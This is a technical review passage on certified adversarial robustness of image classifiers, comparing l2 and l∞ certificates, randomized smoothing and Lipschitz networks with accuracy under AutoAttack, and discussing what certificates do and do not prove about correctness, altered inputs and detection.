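For very small networks, verification can be the fastest way to get an l2 certificate without changing the network. Fromherz and colleagues estimated that smoothing with 100,000 samples would take 4.5 seconds per image on their MNIST networks, compared with medians of 0.03 to 3.1 seconds for their own method. Verification loses this advantage as networks grow, because smoothing time rises only in proportion to the time it takes to run the network once.

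Certificates convert poorly between the l2 and l∞ norms. On CIFAR-10, an l2 ball needs a radius of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, to contain the l∞ ball of radius 2/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images at the slightly smaller l2 radius of 0.42, about ten points less than the best l∞ networks certify at 2/255, even though LipNeXt was also trained on generated images. In the other direction, an l∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 2/255, less than a fifth of the smallest radius that l2 papers usually report.

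## How far does certified accuracy fall short of accuracy under attack, and why?

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), lists an adversarially trained network that classifies 85.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attacks of l2 length up to 0.5. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, SmoothAdv had the highest certified accuracy at that radius, 63.4%. The gap arises partly because certifiers fail to certify some images on which a network is robust, and partly because networks that allow useful certificates are less robust than adversarially trained ones. Attacking a certified network helps to separate these two causes.

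### Certificates and attacks on the same network

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two follow the gradient of a loss, one searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and one uses only the network's scores. Croce and colleagues give a small l∞ example with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which a network classified 46 correctly. The first gradient attack broke 19 of these and the second broke one more, leaving 52% accuracy. A simpler gradient attack on the same images left 58%.

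Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a 37-million-parameter version of BRONet, trained without generated images. Its clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |
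| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 28.7% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255 | 19.7% | 31.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3% | 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack grows from 6.2 percentage points at the smallest radius to 14.4 and then to 22.2 at 108/255. At that radius, the robustness of more than a fifth of all test images is undecided, because the network classifies them correctly and AutoAttack finds no adversarial example for them, but they have no certificate.

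On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a given radius is about the same as accuracy under attack at twice that radius. Certified accuracy is 69.9% at 36/255, and accuracy under attack is 69.7% at 72/255. Linear interpolation between the certified accuracies at 36/255 and 72/255 gives 62.6% at 54/255, the same as the accuracy under attack at 108/255. On the other two datasets, the same relationship holds to within about three percentage points. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the adversarial examples, the margin of a typical image shrinks about half as fast.

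The gap can be much smaller. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3 on a dense network, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. This is 1.72 points below the share that withstood three gradient attacks. Both percentages include images that the network misclassified. The attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, so the true gap may be even smaller.

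The gap is far wider on a dense CIFAR-10 network from the same group. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a certified rate of 46.1% at ε = 0.141, before any allowance for rounding errors. Attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4% of the test images, and the remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the global Lipschitz bound is loose for CIFAR-10.

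The MNIST results complicate that reading. Only 4.3% of MNIST images lacked a certificate, so the gap could not have exceeded 4.3 percentage points. Attacks failed on about 40% of those images. On CIFAR-10, 53.9% of images lacked a certificate, and attacks failed on 38% of them. The two failure rates are almost the same, although the attacks may not have been equally strong. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10 because many more of its images are close enough to the decision boundary for the slack in the certified bound to matter.

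### The best certified networks against adversarial training

Adversarial training puts no constraint on the layers and gives no guarantee, so its results depend on how well others attack the finished network.

RobustBench standardises those attacks by evaluating every network with AutoAttack, and it also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. To be listed, a defence must normally have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation while predicting. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust.

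Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the network that scored 85.0%, a WideResNet with about 270 million parameters, on both real images and images generated by a diffusion model. It ranks first in the l2 table in the benchmark's software package. The newest entries in that package date from 2024, so stronger networks may exist by now.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
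|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | 95.5% | 0.5 | – | 85.0% |
| SmoothAdv | – | 0.5 | 63.4% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% | – |
| BRONet, 37 million parameters | 81.1% | 0.42 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

At radius 0.5, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy is 21.6 points below the adversarially trained network's 85.0% accuracy under attack. The SmoothAdv figure comes from 500 images, so its margin of error is about four points. Deterministic results usually go up to only 108/255, or about 0.42. Any change within that radius is also within 0.5, so the adversarially trained network should keep at least 85.0% accuracy there, which puts LipNeXt at least 29 points behind.

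The gap is much smaller at a radius of 36/255, between 3 and 14 points. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack must lie between 85.0% and its clean accuracy of 95.5%, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 81.7%.

The 74% often quoted for adversarial training is accuracy under l∞ attacks at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, far outside the balls in the table. The 73.7% should instead be compared with l∞ certificates at 8/255. SortNet's 40.4% is the best of those discussed earlier, which leaves a gap of 33 points.

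Mixing the norms can also make the gap appear to close. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) say their network narrows the gap, but they compare l2 certificates with l∞ attacks. Their proof is also flawed. It shows that each block of the network at most doubles the distance between two inputs, then concludes that the same bound holds for a stack of blocks. The bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so the proof does not support the certified radii in their tables.

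### What a better certifier could recover

BRONet classifies 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 108/255, so even a perfect certifier could certify no more than that. Its certificates cover 40.4%, so better certification could recover at most 22 points. A gap of at least 22 points between BRONet and the adversarially trained network would remain, because BRONet itself is less robust.

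Slack probably accounts for a larger share of LipNeXt's shortfall. If LipNeXt follows the same pattern as BRONet, its accuracy under attack at 108/255 would be about 75%, roughly its certified accuracy at half that radius. Slack would then explain about 19 of the 29 points. This is a guess based on one pattern in one network, and running AutoAttack on LipNeXt would settle it.

Results for l∞ show that removing the slack is not enough. Lai and colleagues collected figures from earlier papers in which the same CIFAR-10 networks had been both attacked and certified:

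| Training method (l∞) | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

A perfect certifier could raise the IBP network's certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but the network's accuracy under attack is 38 points lower than that of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Training with interval bounds made the IBP network easy to verify, but it lost most of its potential robustness in the process.

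An adversarially trained network may have a certified accuracy close to zero even though its accuracy under attack is high, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. One example is the teacher in the AD-CERT experiments, which α,β-CROWN could not verify.

Tighter bounding methods do not always help either. Murray compared the global Lipschitz bound with DeepPoly, a linear-bound method similar to CROWN, on the same dense networks. DeepPoly works with l∞ perturbations, so Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside the l2 ball. Both columns count only images that are also classified correctly.

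| Network | l2 ball, global Lipschitz bound | Smaller l∞ box, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 49.4% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 41.3% |

On Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), DeepPoly had lower certified accuracy even though it checked a smaller region (a box), so the global bound is clearly the better tool there. Training had kept the product of the layer norms small but had done nothing to help DeepPoly. DeepPoly led by 5 points on CIFAR-10, but this result is harder to interpret because the lead could come from a tighter bound or from the smaller box.

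### What the constraints cost

In principle, a Lipschitz constraint need not reduce robustness, because any classifier, including an adversarially trained one, can be given new scores that satisfy the constraint and leave its predictions unchanged. The new score of the predicted class at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction, and every other score is zero.

The difference between any two of these scores changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The main case to check is a pair of inputs x and x′ with different predictions and scores d and d′. The ball of radius d around x contains only points of x's class, and the ball of radius d′ around x′ contains only points of the other class, so the balls cannot overlap and x and x′ are at least d + d′ apart. Between x and x′, the difference between two scores changes by at most d + d′. The margin at x is d, so a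 certificate based on this difference covers the full distance to the boundary.

If the network of Wang and colleagues really is robust on 85% of test images, a Lipschitz function exists that certifies all of them at radius 0.5. The difficulty is representing such a function with known layers and finding it by training. Nobody can directly compute the distances to the decision boundary for a large network.

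The trained networks fall well short of this ideal. Lai and colleagues found that no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when the loss rewarded large margins more strongly. They attribute this to the limited capacity that motivated their logit annealing loss. Their lower bound on the average margin loss has the form

loss ≥ error rate − 2C − a term that shrinks with more data.

C is the Rademacher complexity of the losses that the network can produce, a measure of how well they can fit random signs. It is at most L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A CIFAR-10 image with pixels from 0 to 1 has a length of about 29. With L = 1 and τ = 1, C could be as large as 29, which would make the theorem's lower bound on the loss negative. Since the loss can't be negative, the theorem does not explain the observed limit at this scale.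 It supports the general idea that a smaller L leaves less capacity, but not any particular drop in accuracy.

Experiments with larger networks give mixed evidence. Tobler and colleagues compared the 36.0% certified accuracy of their dense CIFAR-10 network with the 78.1% of the best network at the time, and suggested that dense ReLU networks lack the capacity for this task. The same architecture did much better when Murray trained it on EMNIST-ByClass, which has 62 classes of handwritten characters. Its certified accuracy there was 75.4% at ε = 0.3. Whether an architecture is large enough can therefore depend on the task.

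Murray also varied network width on HIGGS, a particle-physics task with two classes and 28 input features. The certified rate stayed near 82.5% as the width rose from 128 to 1,024 neurons, so width was not limiting it. Larger versions of LipNeXt gained little at a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 but kept improving with width on ImageNet. More parameters seem to help much more on large, varied datasets than on small ones.

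### Whether attacks miss adversarial examples

Part of the gap may arise because attacks miss some existing adversarial examples, which makes the accuracy under attack too high. Certificates limit how large this error can be. On BRONet at 36/255, AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples on at most 6.2% of the images, and on the IBP network the attack can have missed them on at most 0.1%. Where the certificates are tight, the attacks have therefore succeeded on nearly all the images that have adversarial examples.

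This does not carry over automatically to adversarially trained networks, which have no comparable certificates. A stronger attack would have to break another 21.6% of all test images to bring the 85.0% of Wang and colleagues down to SmoothAdv's 63.4%. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence lost even more under better attacks, but it was randomised and masked its gradients. Adversarial training has no such mechanism, and researchers have been attacking it since 2018 without causing a comparable drop in accuracy. A loss of a few points to future attacks seems plausible, while a loss of 20 points seems unlikely, though no proof rules it out.

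Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for weaknesses that don't show up in average results. They picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which they estimated to be close to a decision boundary, and replaced each label with the most likely wrong class. They then trained a network adversarially on the altered data. For each image whose false label the network had learned, they searched for an l∞ change of up to 8/255 that would make the network predict the original label.

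The search succeeded on 91.1% of these images, while an ordinary attack at the same radius succeeded on only 36.8% of correctly classified images. The contrast shows that individual predictions can be fragile even when the average looks acceptable. But a false label conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images, so its influence on the prediction should be weak. The result is therefore not evidence that attacks overlook adversarial examples on normal test images.

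### More data helps both sides

Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 points of certified accuracy per doubling of the training set. At that rate, LipNeXt would need nearly six more doublings to make up 29 points. Generated images give a smaller gain per doubling. On CIFAR-100, adding 1 million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 40.2% to 49.1% at a radius of 36/255, and from 20.3% to 27.2% at 108/255.

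Adversarial training benefits just as much. The RobustBench tables contain several versions of the same WideResNet design, all tested at an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Additional real images | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

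The total gain is 13.6 points, although training methods also improved over these years. BRONet gained a similar 12 points at 108/255 from generated images, though the norm and network differ. A shortage of data therefore lowers the accuracy of both kinds of network but explains little of the difference between them. LipNeXt, also trained on generated images, is still at least 29 points behind at 0.42.

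Additional training data also reduces the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that comes with robustness. The standard network in the RobustBench tables has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and an accuracy of zero under l∞ attacks at 8/255. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone lowered clean accuracy to 85.3%, and adding generated images raised it to 93.3%. In the l2 setting, with attacks at 0.5, the network of Wang and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.5%, slightly more than the standard network, though it is also larger. Certified networks now have nearly the same clean accuracy, with 92.7% for the largest LipNeXt. LipNeXt's remaining weakness is mainly its certified accuracy at larger radii.

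### Limits that bind certifiers

Some verification methods cannot become tight, however much computation they use. In a 2019 paper separate from their work on SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues studied verifiers that replace each neuron's activation with a convex region, one neuron at a time. They put these verifiers in a common framework and used more than 22 years of processor time to solve its tightest version exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting bounds were not much better than those from faster verifiers, and most of the gap to the attack results remained. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

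The network with two hidden neurons from the discussion of verifiers illustrates the barrier. Its exact robust radius is 0.50, but linear bounds gave only 0.41, and no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region can do better. This is because the upper line that encloses a ReLU is already as low as possible, and both neurons can reach their upper lines together at the input (ε, 0). The semidefinite relaxation overcomes the barrier by linking the two neurons, and branch and bound does so by splitting them into cases.

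The barrier therefore applies to a family of methods, not to verification in general. Other certifiers have different limits: complete verifiers take too long, smoothing uses only the vote shares, and a global Lipschitz constant has to cover regions far from any real image. These limits restrict what each method can prove about a network, but they don't make the network more fragile.

### Limits that bind every classifier

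If two classes overlap or come very close together, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on all their inputs. Suppose two equally common classes differ only in one direction, along which they have Gaussian distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier puts the boundary at 0, and its accuracy is Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or 97.7%. The remaining 2.3% is the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

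An attacker with a budget of ε can move every input a distance ε towards the boundary. The best possible robust accuracy is then Φ((1 − ε)/0.5) for ε below 1, which is Φ(1), or 84.1%, at ε = 0.5. The classifier is linear, so its certificates are exact and certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy. The 13.6-point drop therefore comes entirely from the data.

Nobody knows the corresponding limit for CIFAR-10, because calculating it would require knowing the true distribution of images and labels. The same limit applies to an adversarially trained network. If that network's 85.0% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 is close to its true robust accuracy, overlap between the classes can lower accuracy by at most about 15 points at that radius. Overlap cannot explain why certified networks do worse than the adversarially trained network on the same images.

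Another general limit is the number of parameters. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for models whose error on noisy training data is below the noise level. If such a model has p parameters and is trained on n points of d numbers each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), for a broad class of input distributions. Keeping the constant small therefore takes around nd parameters, far more than fitting the data alone requires.

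For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is less than the 256 million parameters of the smaller LipNeXt trained with generated images. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images of 150,528 numbers each, nd is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. This fits the finding that width still helps on ImageNet. These comparisons are rough, because the formula omits constant factors and assumes noisy labels. They also fail for CIFAR-10 with 4 million generated images, where nd rises to about 12 billion but doubling LipNeXt's size barely improved its accuracy at 108/255.

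The law also applies to adversarially trained networks, but it is less of a problem for them. It limits the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and a network can be very steep far from any real image and still be robust near the test images. An attack confined to a small ball around a test image never reaches those regions, but a certificate based on a global constant must account for them at every input.

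Wu and colleagues extended the law to any distribution on a bounded region, with a minimum Lipschitz constant of the order of n^(1/d). For image data this grows extremely slowly. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, it is 1.004 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 1.005 for 4 million images. The extended law therefore gives almost no information about how the size of an image dataset affects robustness.

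More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to a question that Bubeck and Sellke had left open, namely whether a model that is robust on its training data is also robust on new data. They consider a model that predicts a number between −1 and 1 and measure its squared error under the worst perturbation of length ρ. The error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at least

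σ² − (√E + Lρ)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and E is the training error without perturbations. The second term is an upper bound on the training error under attack, since a perturbation of length ρ moves the output by at most Lρ. The first term is there because no model can have an average error below σ² on new data.

Suppose the labels are −1 or 1 and about 7% of them are wrong, so the noise variance σ² is about 0.25. A model with Lipschitz constant L = 1 and a mean squared training error of 0.01 has a mean squared error of at most (0.1 + 0.14)², or about 0.06, on the training data under perturbations of length 0.14. On new data its error is at least 0.25. The model has memorised the wrong labels smoothly enough to be robust around the training inputs, but this does not help on new inputs.

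More and colleagues then show that Wu's bound keeps the same order under robust losses when they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. If they consider only functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on ρ and on the number of training points. These results show that a small Lipschitz constant does not protect against overfitting, but they concern squared error and do not give a maximum accuracy for any classifier.

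## Does a certificate show that the prediction is correct or the input genuine?

A certificate shows neither. It proves that every input within a stated distance of the one received gets the same prediction, and the proof uses only the network and that input. Brau and colleagues note that a stable prediction is not necessarily correct. If the network is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction for every input within that distance. Proving correctness would require the true label, which is not available when the classifier is in use.

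Certificates for image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, have the same limit. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) derives certificates for the share of pixels classified correctly and for the rate of missed pixels, but both need the true labels. For a new, unlabelled image, the method can certify only how many pixels will keep their predicted class.

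### How many certified predictions are wrong

The dense CIFAR-10 network that Murray tested has a certified rate of 46.12% at ε = 0.141, assuming exact arithmetic, but a certified accuracy of only 35.95%. The remaining 10.17% of test images are certified for the wrong class, so 22% of the certified predictions are wrong. On MNIST, only 34 of 9,574 certified predictions are wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from Murray's figures.

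| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy | Errors among certified | Errors among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% | 42% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 83.07% | 86.17% | 75.37% | 12.5% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22.1% | 60% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 82.88% | 62.69% | 24.4% | 46% |

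On HIGGS and EMNIST-ByClass, the certified rate is higher than the clean accuracy, so some certified predictions must be wrong. Classes that look alike probably explain some of these errors. EMNIST-ByClass treats capital and small letters as separate classes even when they have the same shape. On EMNIST-Balanced, which merges such pairs, 8.4% of certified predictions are wrong.

A certificate is evidence that the prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, 78% of certified predictions are correct, compared with 40% of uncertified ones, because the network tends to have larger margins on images it classifies correctly. But this is a statistical pattern in unaltered test images. The robustness proof does not depend on the pattern, and an attacker can craft inputs that do not follow it.

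### Certificates for altered inputs

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Papers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, assuming that the input is genuine and the prediction is correct. For an arbitrary input, the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. If an attacker has already altered the input, that nearest input could be the genuine original.

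Their Theorem 1 states that a certificate may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, and therefore that its existence "does not intrinsically provide any information" about whether someone has attacked the input. Their example, similar to the program that answers "cat" to every image, is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34.

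The example proves that a certificate alone implies neither correctness nor authenticity, but not that certificates carry no information. For that, they would have to be equally common among right and wrong predictions, or among genuine and altered inputs. This is true of a constant classifier, but Murray's networks certify correct predictions far more often than wrong ones. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same if the attacker cannot move an input further than the certified distance. They add, correctly, that the prediction may have been wrong from the start and that the attacker may still have altered the input.

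They also argue that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable and actionable information. This is hard to defend, because most certifiers are incomplete, so a missing certificate proves nothing, and 40% of the uncertified predictions on CIFAR-10 were correct.

An attacker who may exceed the certified distance can obtain a certificate for a wrong class. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered photographs in ways that are hard to notice but large in l2 distance. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65 for the wrong class, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the altered images had the smaller mean radius, 0.38 against 0.61, possibly because the researchers tried only ten target classes. The certificates are all valid. An image with a certified radius of 0.65 for a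 wrong class is at least 0.65 away from every image the classifier assigns to the right class, so the alteration exceeded the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues mention a possible rule of thumb that altered inputs have smaller certified radii because they tend to be close to the decision boundary, but stress that no theory supports it. The CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues contradict it, so a large radius does not reliably indicate that an image is genuine.

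### Whether published radii help attackers

An attacker who knows the certified radius has no reason to search inside it. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used certified radii to guide an attack on smoothed classifiers and found smaller successful changes than attacks that ignore the radii did. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median change had an l2 length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack, at almost the same success rate. Every successful change was outside the certified ball, so no certificate failed. The researchers recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius.

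In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue from this that using certificates may weaken security. Setting aside the danger that users misunderstand "certified", the experiments support a narrower conclusion. They compare attacks with and without knowledge of the radii on the same certified classifiers, but they don't compare those classifiers with ordinary ones, which can be much easier to attack. For example, the margin of the unconstrained ResNet-56 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

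Under the usual threat model, the attacker can also see the network's weights and compute the certificates from them. Keeping the radii secret therefore helps only if the attacker has no access to the network.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

A prediction can also be too stable. If the ball around an image of a 3 contains an image that people would read as a 5, certifying the prediction "3" throughout the ball proves that the network classifies the 5 as a 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) called such images invariance adversarial examples and tested how easily they could make them.

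Researchers took 100 MNIST test digits and used a program to make each resemble a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of the digits at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The alterations by hand succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

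The researchers then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l∞ radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network returned the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof behind the 87% was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

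Training for robustness made this failure more common. When an alteration within the l∞ limit of 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time. A network adversarially trained at that limit never did, and one trained against l2 changes of up to 2 did so 5% of the time. These percentages come from a small sample, since only about a fifth of the alterations at this limit changed the human label.

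The usual l2 balls are much smaller. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.4 gives an l2 length of 11.2, seven times the radius of 1.58 that Leino and colleagues used. The closest example, from a variant that limits the number of altered pixels instead, changed 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. That change has an l2 length of at most √20, or about 4.5, which is almost three times 1.58.

The distances are also large for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an l2 change of 19. ImageNet certificates usually cover radii of up to 3. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that changing each colour value by up to 25/255 can reliably mislead human labellers. Such a change has an l2 length of up to 5.4, more than ten times the usual radii.

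Invariance failures should therefore be rare at the usual l2 radii, except in tasks where a few pixels determine the label. Within a radius of 3, an attacker can change all three colour values of twelve pixels by half their range. That might be enough to turn a distant traffic light from red to green.

A different measure of distance could in principle prevent the problem. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) scales the size of a change according to its direction, so that inputs with different true labels are always more than 1 apart. Under this measure, a perfectly accurate classifier is robust at radius 1 everywhere. But computing the measure exactly requires knowing the true class of every input. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different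 classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

### If the network was right about the original

For attacks within ε, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reply directly to the objection that altered inputs can be certified too. Suppose a system certifies every input at radius ε and abstains if certification fails. An attacker moves an original input x by at most ε and submits the result, x′. If x′ is certified, x is inside the certified ball around x′, so the network gives both the same prediction. If the network was right about x, it is also right about x′, provided the alteration has not changed the true label.

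Mangal and colleagues state this as a theorem: an input that passes is not an adversarial example, meaning that no attack changed the network's prediction. The input may still have been altered, and the network may have been wrong about the original.

The largest LipNeXt misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. If a system using it answers only when it can certify the received image at a radius of 36/255, no attack within that distance can make it answer wrongly on more than 7.3% of the test images, because each answer it gives is the network's answer for the original image. An attacker can still force it to abstain. Moving an image by ε can reduce its certified radius by up to ε, so only images with an original radius of at least 72/255 are sure to be certified after an attack. LipNeXt correctly classifies and certifies 68.6% of test images at that radius, so the system is guaranteed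 to answer at least that share correctly under any such attack.

Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, because it counts only predictions that match the labels in the test data. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a valid lower bound on accuracy under attack if true labels do not change within ε of a genuine input and genuine inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. They cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the second condition. For the MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.4, the bound of 87% fails because the labels people assign do change within that radius.

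### Detection and its cost

If a certified classifier abstains whenever certification fails, it acts as a detector of successful attacks. It does not detect tampering in general, because an altered input is still certified if it is far enough from the decision boundary.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector robust at ε, and vice versa. A detector is robust at ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Adding an option to reject inputs therefore does not avoid the basic difficulty of robust classification. The conversions generally take too much computation to be practical, although a certifier offers an efficient approximation for building the detector. They can still be used to check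 whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Of 14 published detectors without proofs, 12 had reported results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any known.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects every input whose margin is at most √2 Lε. This is the same test as certifying the received input at ε, so the detector catches all successful attacks within ε if L is a valid Lipschitz constant.

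For ordinary pretrained networks, the known bounds on L are so large that the detector would reject almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L near each input, which weakens the guarantee because the estimate may be too low. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tried within the permitted distance, but only 62% to 82% of the attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee. At ε = 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarially training the network reduced this to 32.2%, with at least 99% of the attacks still rejected.

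## Which changes to an input does an l2 ball cover?

An l2 ball covers faint changes to every pixel and stronger changes to a few. It leaves out many changes that people would barely notice, such as moving a picture sideways by one pixel, and an attacker who can make such changes has no reason to stay inside the ball.

### Converting to other norms

The l1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, while the l∞ norm measures only the largest one. For any perturbation δ of an input with d numbers,

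‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

An l2 certificate of radius r covers the l1 ball of radius r, but only the l∞ ball of radius r/√d. Neither ball can be larger, because changing a single value by r, or every value by r/√d, already produces a perturbation with l2 norm r.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule as their Theorem 2. The lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. If a certificate covers radius r under the lp norm, the first uncovered perturbations have an lq norm just above

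min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

A certificate with an l2 radius below 1 does not cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, so it gives no guarantee against attackers who may change a few values by any amount. Such changes may or may not alter the prediction.

The usual l∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Covering them takes the following l2 radii:

| | l∞ budget 2/255 | l∞ budget 4/255 | l∞ budget 8/255 |
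|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Converting an l2 certificate to an l∞ certificate can still be useful on CIFAR-10. The smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 62.8% at l2 radius 0.5, so its certified accuracy at an l∞ budget of 2/255 is at least 62.8%. The best networks trained for that budget reach 66.0%. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is only 29% at radius 3, and an l∞ budget of 4/255 requires twice that radius.

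### Why other kinds of noise do not help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that smoothing with other noise distributions might give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise distribution cannot remove the factor √d for l∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each pixel from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. But an attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd. As d grows, the attack outgrows the noise by a factor of √d, so the l∞ radius shrinks in proportion to σ/√d. With the vote shares pA and pB, no certificate that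 holds for all classifiers can exceed

σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

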